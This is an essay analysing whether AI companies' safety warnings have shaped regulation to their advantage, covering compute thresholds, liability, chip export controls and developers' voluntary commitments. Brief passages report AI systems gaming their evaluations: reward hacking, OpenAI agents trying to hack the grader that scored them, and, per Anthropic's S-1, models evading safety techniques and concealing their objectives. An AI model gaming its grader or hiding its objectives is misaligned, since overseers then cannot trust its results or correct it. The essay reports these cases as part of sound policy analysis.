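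The number of models above a fixed threshold has already risen quickly. The Future Society counted two models above 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. Epoch AI counted 30 about a year later, according to an update cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). In the United States, the revenue tests would protect small developers from the heaviest duties even if their models crossed the threshold. In Europe, small developers would depend on the Commission to use its power to raise the threshold.

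Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds could also miss high-performing models, which has proved the more serious weakness. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This implies that SB 53's duties did not apply to those models, even though some of them advanced the frontier. The exemption therefore benefited one of the richest developers as well as start-ups. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ would probably cover more of its own models, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to burden only its competitors. David Sacks's objection that a threshold of 10²⁵ would hurt small developers is strong if compute is the only test, but adding a revenue test would largely answer it.

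New York's original law partly addressed efficient training by covering models distilled from a frontier model, meaning models trained on its outputs. The March amendments removed that clause. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be necessary. Such a threshold would cover efficient developers, but a small company might not know whether a rule applied to it until it had trained and tested its model.

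### Rules for the companies that use the models

IBM and Google have favored regulating particular uses of AI over regulating the models themselves. Regulating uses puts more of the work on companies that build applications, and many of those companies are small. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistical office estimated that a "high-risk" system under the Act would cost about $600,000 to bring into compliance and $100,000 a year after that. For a firm with $5 million in annual revenue, the initial cost would be about 12 percent of that revenue.

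Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that such rules can also make products less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system to some level of safety, then a specialist firm improves it and sells it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

Suppose each company earns 12 for every unit of safety in the final product. Bringing the system to safety level *s* costs the developer 1.5*s*², and adding *t* more units costs the specialist *t*². The developer stops at 4, where its marginal cost equals the 12 it earns per unit (3*s* = 12). The specialist adds 6 for the same reason (2*t* = 12), so the product ends up at 10.

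If a law requires the final product to reach 9, the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist. The developer's revenue falls from 120 to 108, but it saves the 24 it was spending on safety.

| Rule | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | 96 | 84 |
| Product must reach 9 | 0 | 9 | 108 | 27 |
| Product must reach 11 | 0 | 11 | 132 | 11 |
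| Developer must reach 5, product must reach 12 | 5 | 12 | 106.5 | 95 |

If a rule binds only the specialist, a weak one makes the product less safe, and a stronger one makes it safer at the specialist's expense. The developer profits in either case. When the rules bind both companies, the product is safest and both earn more than they would without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

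This example splits the revenue equally, whereas in the full model the companies bargain over the split. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules backfire in a wide range of settings, provided that the developer would have invested something in safety anyway and the specialist was making a profit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a different model and finds that a downstream safety standard does not reduce investment in safety, although a very strict one may lead firms to stop using the AI system. Backfiring is therefore a risk to guard against, but not a certainty. Laufer and colleagues' result still shows that a large developer can gain by asking governments to regulate uses instead of models, even if it never mentions danger.

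### Liability, or no federal rule

Some critics of safety rules would rather let injured people sue. Liability costs a developer nothing until something goes wrong, which seems to suit a small company. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. A developer that could pay in full expects to lose $5 million a year. A start-up with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so it expects to lose only $50,000 a year. Liability therefore favours the start-up but gives it much less reason to be careful.

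The advantage reverses if customers or the law require insurance for the whole amount. The start-up would then pay at least $5 million a year, a quarter of its revenue if it sells $20 million of services. Large developers can cover more of the risk themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers would be unable to pay for the harm they caused. It also argues that courts would probably not hold them liable for many harms that arise from several AI agents interacting, because it is hard to prove which agent was responsible.

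A government can have both liability and safety rules. Anthropic's June framework states that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from claims under state law. The leaked draft bill also preserved state common law on liability, according to Anthropic lobbyist Anthony Cimino, quoted by Mowshowitz.

Having no federal rule may favour large companies too. a16z's *AI Model Facts* argues that different disclosure rules in 50 states would be hardest on firms with small legal and engineering teams. This is less of a problem for frontier models, since New York copied most of California's definitions and Cooley thinks a company could largely use one compliance programme for both states. The government can also control developers without a dedicated statute. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic rested on no published test that a competitor could have prepared for,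 and a start-up with one product and no lobbyists would have found such an order much harder to survive.

### Rules aimed at particular competitors

Some proposed measures would deliberately burden named competitors. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and warned that the Chinese government could force the company to manipulate its models. OpenAI suggested that the United States and its closest allies prohibit Chinese models that create security risks. By then, DeepSeek was giving away its R1 model, which competed with OpenAI's paid products.

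OpenAI had also told the press it had evidence that DeepSeek used distillation to copy its models. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages in its training data included some. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $480,000 in total, far less than developing a frontier model.

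The security argument is that a copied model may have the original's dangerous skills without its safeguards, and the commercial argument is that competitors should not get the results of expensive research cheaply. Anthropic's June proposal would create channels for large developers to tell the government and one another about distillation attacks and how they detect and prevent them. Sharing this information would help against fraud, but it would also let the leading companies coordinate against the firms that undercut them.

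Limits on chips affect Chinese developers much more than any reporting rule affects an American start-up. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to Nvidia chips they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

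Moonshot's latest model was 64 days behind the leaders when it came out. If the company released a model every six months, each starting 64 days behind, it would be about eight months behind just before each new release, or about 14 months behind if it released one every year. The leading American developers would gain from this, as would American companies that release open-weight models. Huawei might also gain, because Chinese firms would have more reason to buy its chips. Nvidia and foreign data centres would lose sales, and customers everywhere would wait longer for cheap alternatives.

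In his June 2026 essay, Amodei included chip controls among the policies Anthropic has long supported, and warned that powerful AI could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy". If he is right, the purpose of the controls is to slow Chinese developers, and Anthropic's profit is a side effect. Anthropic would profit equally if he were wrong, so the profit is not evidence of whether he is right. The companies' position on distillation is easier to assess. Both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. National security cannot explain why the ban applies to American start-ups as well as Chinese ones.

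## Has talk of safety captured regulators?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest because industry influenced the people who made it. A company can therefore lobby for a rule and profit from it without having captured the government, if the rule serves the public interest. A bad policy that officials came up with by themselves is not capture either. Stigler wrote mainly about industries that want regulation, but this definition also covers companies that get rules weakened or dropped.

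David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear. For his charge to be true, the company's influence must also have come from warnings of danger and not from, say, promises of jobs or talk of competition with China.

People disagree about what the public interest is. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues heard 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and the other goals included innovation, fairness, privacy and legal certainty. Someone who expects a catastrophe may see a voluntary rule as a betrayal of the public, while someone who expects AI to cure diseases may see a strict one that way.

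Causation is harder still. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. Suppose an honest regulator adopts a policy that a given company wants half the time and a captured one does so 90 percent of the time. An observer who thought capture 30 percent likely, and then saw such a policy, should raise that figure only to

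(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 44 percent.

A match between policy and a company's wishes is weaker evidence of capture in AI, because the companies want different things. When Meta and Anthropic take opposite sides on a bill, any outcome will suit one of them. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, since companies and investors who oppose regulation make them too.

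### Which arguments reach officials

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but no one then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10.

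Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The majority worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One said AI developers had not yet sold enough for this to be a goal, and the other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Both reasons are weaker now, since Anthropic has large sales and probably trained most of its 2026 models for far less than a billion dollars.

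Most of the interviewees' examples of agenda-setting were not warnings about AI. Companies told officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or that open-source models drive economic growth. Some executives said that real engineers understood AI too well to be afraid of it. Several experts did think that voluntary safety policies such as Anthropic's were setting the agenda for later laws. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The counts also cover only what experts had noticed, and don't measure whether any of it changed policy.

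Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for the same thing in the news. They searched 100 articles for the "mechanisms" of capture on their own list of 27, which ranged from lobbying to bribery. Of the articles, 25 came from the researchers' own collection. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the EU's final negotiations over the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none.

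They also recorded the arguments that the articles reported in favour of industry's position.

| Argument | Share of the 100 articles |
|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% |
| Rules are needless red tape | 15% |
| The national interest is at stake | Between 12% and 15% |
| Competitiveness matters more than oversight | 12% |
| Rules are unclear or inconsistent | 7% |

The researchers grouped the arguments into 11 types, and none of them is that AI might escape control or kill people. This is striking because the British and South Korean summits were about AI safety, so reporters could easily have quoted such warnings. The national-interest argument appeals to a different fear, that of falling behind another country.

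The study has serious weaknesses as a measure of capture. Two people coded each of the 100 articles separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection but 3 percent of the Reuters stories, so the results depend heavily on the choice of sources. Many of the instances are companies breaking or stretching copyright, privacy or labour law, which may be wrong but doesn't necessarily influence any regulator. The list of mechanisms includes playing down risks but has no entry for exaggerating them, although coders could describe the arguments in their own words.

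Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still call on policymakers to treat it as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than a count of news stories can support. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that companies arguing against oversight in public mostly said it would cost too much.

Companies can also influence officials by overwhelming them with technical material, which researchers call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using written comments to American federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. After removing short and duplicate comments, they used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations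 cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses, whereas businesses should cite the most if they were overwhelming regulators with research. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

Self-citation was common in every kind of organisation, and just 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of it. They included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This does not rule out capture by AI developers, because the business group includes every kind of company that commented and the study does not measure whether any comment influenced an agency. A developer whose executives can meet a cabinet secretary also has little need to rely on citations in public comments.

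### Safety as a reason to wait

Talk of safety could also weaken regulation, if officials believe that companies already have the danger under control. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes this argument about evaluations, the tests developers use to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous when they promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level, but describe the same science as new and unsettled when a legislature wants to write it into law. In his 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Dario Amodei called the science's "nascency" a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had used the same word in a 2023 submission to the government.

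Both claims can be true, because a test can be good enough to guide a company that is free to change it next month but too immature to write into law. Yew and Judge argue that when officials accept both claims, governments and universities work on improving the tests, often with industry money, and their involvement makes the voluntary system look more trustworthy. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, often does not publish its results or say whether a company acted on them. Yew and Judge compare this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

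Yew and Judge's argument is conceptual, and they do not claim the tests are useless. They show that companies asked governments to wait, but not that any government waited because companies asked. The best evidence that one did may be Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in which he objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. But he had also heard from Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, who opposed the bill for economic reasons.

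A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which turned the voluntary safety plans into a legal duty for the largest developers. This could mean that voluntary standards prepare the way for law. It also fits the suspicion of one person Wei and colleagues interviewed, that large companies like to see their existing practices written into law because it costs them little and forces competitors to catch up.

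### Does extinction crowd out discrimination?

Kayser-Bril supports his charge that warnings of extinction distract from present harms by pointing out that European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such warnings distract the public.

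Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate problems such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

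Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not make them think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment that rating also rose, by 0.18. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only result that favoured the critics. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

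This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction theory, but Kayser-Bril was writing about politicians. A survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliament has limited time, and a committee that spends six months on runaway AI may have to postpone a bill on hiring software. The participants also read the items only once and answered immediately, whereas politicians have heard these warnings for years.

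The laws themselves are a more direct test. The EU's final AI Act kept its rules on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and added duties for the largest general-purpose models. President Biden's order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as catastrophic risk. In both cases talk of extinction seems to have added rules without removing any. An amendment in force since July 2026 did postpone the EU's high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. But by Birhane and colleagues' account, the Commission had taken up industry's call to "simplify" its digital laws, which is an argument about red tape rather than extinction.

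### What Washington did

If fear had produced the kind of regulatory capture that Sacks describes, the federal government's record since 2023 would probably include binding rules that new companies find hard to meet.

| Date | Federal action | Binding? | Effect on new companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden orders developers of the largest models to report their safety tests | Yes | Very small, since few companies trained such models |
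| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | Removes the duty | None |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump creates a framework for giving the government early access to new models | No | No formal duty |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's two most advanced models | Yes, for Anthropic | Removes a competitor's best products for almost three weeks |
| 29 September 2026 | Leading companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | No formal duty |

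Biden's order, which followed a year of warnings from the companies' leaders, came closest. But it required reports rather than licences, and the Commerce Department's rule for collecting them would have covered only a few well-resourced companies. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before that rule had taken effect.

Seventeen months later, Trump signed a new order, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares to the one he had revoked. Under the new order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop a classified process for testing the models' hacking abilities and decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. The order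 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos probably helped bring this about. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* credits Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber with "effectively reshaping the administration’s approach to AI policy". That is a lawyer's reading, not testimony from the White House, but the timing and the order's focus on hacking both support it. Such influence is not enough to show capture, because independent tests had confirmed that Mythos was unusually good at breaking into computers, and governments ought to respond to accurate warnings.

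The dangers of AI seem to have brought the subject to Trump's attention, but the economic argument made him hesitate to act. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that less than two weeks before signing the order, he postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* also reports that he withdrew an earlier version over concerns about competitiveness.

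Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive concerned access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted the controls at the end of the month, after the company agreed to security commitments. The controls are evidence against the claim that Anthropic had captured the government through fear.

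In September the companies signed an accord with Trump that set out new voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, so the companies would choose their auditors before the standards were final. This is close to the arrangement Yew and Judge describe, in which industry adopts the language of oversight and keeps much of the control. The commitments also go further than federal law previously required. Whether they count as capture depends on whether Congress would otherwise have passed something stronger.

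### Fear, growth or the government's own reasons

The case that fear of AI has led to regulatory capture is strongest where the rules are least public. Techdirt quotes an Axios report that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating models, although it had invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to hear an overview. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. A newcomer cannot easily comply with rules it has not seen, so an informal system could protect the companies invited to the overview. So far, though, the known restrictions have fallen on OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody has identified a start-up that the framework kept out.

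Promises of growth and national advantage explain more of the regulatory record than talk of safety does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Both companies and politicians have argued along these lines. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A month earlier, Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Supporters of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws said that America would otherwise lose to China. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury).

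Abiri also argues that giving up safeguards gains a country only a brief lead, since the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This bears on whether these policies go against the public interest. The argument is a fair objection to anyone who promises a lasting advantage. It is less persuasive against people who think even a few months could matter in a war, and it does not show that the safeguards would have worked.

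The causal link is uncertain here too. Trump had political reasons to revoke his predecessor's order and may have believed in the race with China before any AI company mentioned it, in which case the industry did not need to capture him. The argument about China has also failed at important moments. The Senate rejected the ban on state laws almost unanimously, and in November 2026 the government tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips, which cost Nvidia sales.

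Some decisions are best explained as the government's own. No major developer is known to have asked for the June controls on Anthropic, which came during a wider quarrel between the company and the government. On 26 March, a federal judge, Rita Lin, had granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its case over being blacklisted by the Pentagon, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble and McSherry (2026) argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the Pentagon acted to punish the company. They call the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best". The June controls may also have had a real security purpose, since the government ended them in exchange for security commitments.

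Trump's statements do not follow any company's line for long. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump described fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed the accord. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", and on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A president frightened into protecting the leading developers would hardly talk like this. The last remark would fit a government won over by promises of growth, but such a government would probably not have taken the country's most advanced models off the market in June.

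## Do the developers' actions match their warnings?

Nobody can observe what an executive believes, but someone who believes a warning should behave differently from someone who merely finds it useful. Four tests check for such differences.

| Test | What passing it would show | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the belief come before the commercial interest? | The speaker did not invent the danger to sell a product | Why the speaker repeats the warning now |
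| Does the speaker tell every audience the same thing? | The speaker does not tailor the warning to the listener | Whether the warning is true |
| Does the speaker accept a cost? | The aim matters to the speaker at least as much as the loss | Whether the speaker expected to earn the loss back |
| Does the commitment hold when it becomes expensive? | The promise really limits the company | Whether the promise was wise |

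### Early writings

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both pass the first test. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to regulate it, probably through a new agency, and thanked Amodei for reading the drafts. When Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, he was returning to an idea he had held before he had an AI company to protect. But he also wrote in 2015 that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and by the end of that year he was co-chairing OpenAI, which he presumably counted among the good guys.

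Amodei and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. One of the problems they described was reward hacking, in which a machine finds an unintended way to score well. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. Ten years later, the Hugging Face incident alarmed Amodei partly because OpenAI's agents had tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. His concern about controlling AI is clearly long-standing. But the 2016 paper dealt with practical faults in machine learning and did not forecast a catastrophe, so it is weaker evidence about his more extreme warnings.

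### Private emails and a public filing

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of its founders' private emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a non-profit whose staff would earn start-up-like pay if it succeeded, and said it would "aggressively support all regulation". The email matches his public statements at the time on danger and regulation. It also shows that competition with Google and generous pay were part of the plan from the start.

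However, the emails also show that OpenAI's founders expected its openness to end, which recruits who joined for that openness did not know. In December 2015, OpenAI said publicly that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. The next month its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AI came closer, although sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup".

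A securities filing is a harder test, because investors can sue over a registration statement that contains a material falsehood or omits something important. Anthropic filed its statement on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

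Lawyers have their own reason to include such warnings. A company is harder to sue if a danger it disclosed to investors comes true, so leaving out a risk exposes it to more liability than exaggerating one. But the law did not dictate the length of the warnings. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic used 93 pages to describe its risks, while Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI, used 38.

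Anthropic's S-1 filing played down risks that Amodei, its chief executive, has warned about. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, but Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the control of AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. In September Amodei had said publicly that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

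The two positions are compatible if humans supervise each step, and Amodei makes this distinction in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted to prevent "full" self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human intervention or understanding. Even so, investors mainly heard that Anthropic had to speed this process up, while the public mainly heard that it had to slow down.

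The threat of liability may also have made Anthropic more forthcoming. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. On 2 November it added to the filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its estimate may have risen between the two statements, but a company selling shares could not safely omit such a development.

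### Who has paid for a principle?

Anthropic's most expensive stand was over government use of its models and had little to do with runaway AI. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because those would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that the company warned investors the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

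Hours after the refusal, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But the dispute also brought customers to Anthropic, whose app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused. The episode is good evidence that the company will risk money for some of its principles, but we can infer little from it about whether its leaders expect a catastrophe.

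Individuals have sometimes given clearer evidence that their warnings are sincere. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Someone who was only pretending to be worried would have had a strong financial reason to sign. OpenAI later let him keep the shares.

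### Promises that weakened

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team ten months later, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its share. Computing power was scarce by then, so keeping the promise would have meant taking chips away from products that earned money.

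In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it narrowed that promise in February 2026. The revised policy, quoted by Axios, commits the company to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead.

The company argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This argument is serious and may be correct, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when others are not pausing. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, saying that it might relax its requirements if a rival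 released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that all the companies "succumb to the incentives". He thinks they could have avoided the problem by asking years ago for their voluntary commitments to become law.

### The plan to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei tried to address the same incentives. Anthropic committed to the first of his three steps, embedded evaluators, on its own, but the other two would depend on other companies and governments. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the weak models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

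Karpf thought Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. The company was still pursuing the sale on 17 November, when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It could probably have afforded to wait, since by Mowshowitz's reading it had $131 billion on hand. But a delay would not by itself have slowed any research, so whether Amodei delayed the sale is an odd measure of how seriously he takes the danger.

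Karpf's objection to the evaluators is stronger. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks take supervisors seriously because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that enforcement, he expected the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He also cited the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

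METR has publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports, which a captured auditor would not have done, so its record so far is better than this comparison suggests. But Anthropic's redactions still give it control over much of what outsiders can learn.

Amodei answered his critics more fully in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He defends a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in that practice. He admits that this strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

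Some of the developers' actions are visible from outside. The White House accord of September 2026 recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also thinks that competition among companies to adopt good practices isn't worthwhile if even the best company's practices are inadequate, because it also brings dangerous AI closer.

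The essay's most concrete news was that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

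*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are that close, Anthropic may not have had a "significant lead", in which case its weakened policy would not have required any delay.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer pause, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thought this figure slightly too low. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay, so most of the progress would happen anyway. If the estimate is right, Anthropic also gives up little of its research lead, although it may lose sales if customers get the next model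 six weeks later.

The chips were also unlikely to sit idle, because Anthropic could use any capacity freed by the delay to serve customers. It was so short of computing power that it spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. The transfer of 100 employees may therefore be the larger sacrifice, since such people are hard to replace.

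As an experiment, Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. This promise is less prominent than the training delay but could matter more. Lifland's group estimates that continuing it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei recommended that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group thought would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but the waiting period could plausibly have the larger effect because each model helps to build the next, so the wait slows every round, whereas the training delay happens once.

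### A safety measure or a cartel?

David Sacks called the second of Amodei's steps, a common limit on the pace of progress, a cartel. Competitors who agree to produce less normally break American antitrust law, and good intentions are not a defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether the engineers were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

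Agreements about the pace of technology can harm the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, which slowed a technology that protected people. Amodei has a better purpose, since he wants to slow a technology that endangers people, but companies could use meetings about a slowdown to discuss prices or customers.

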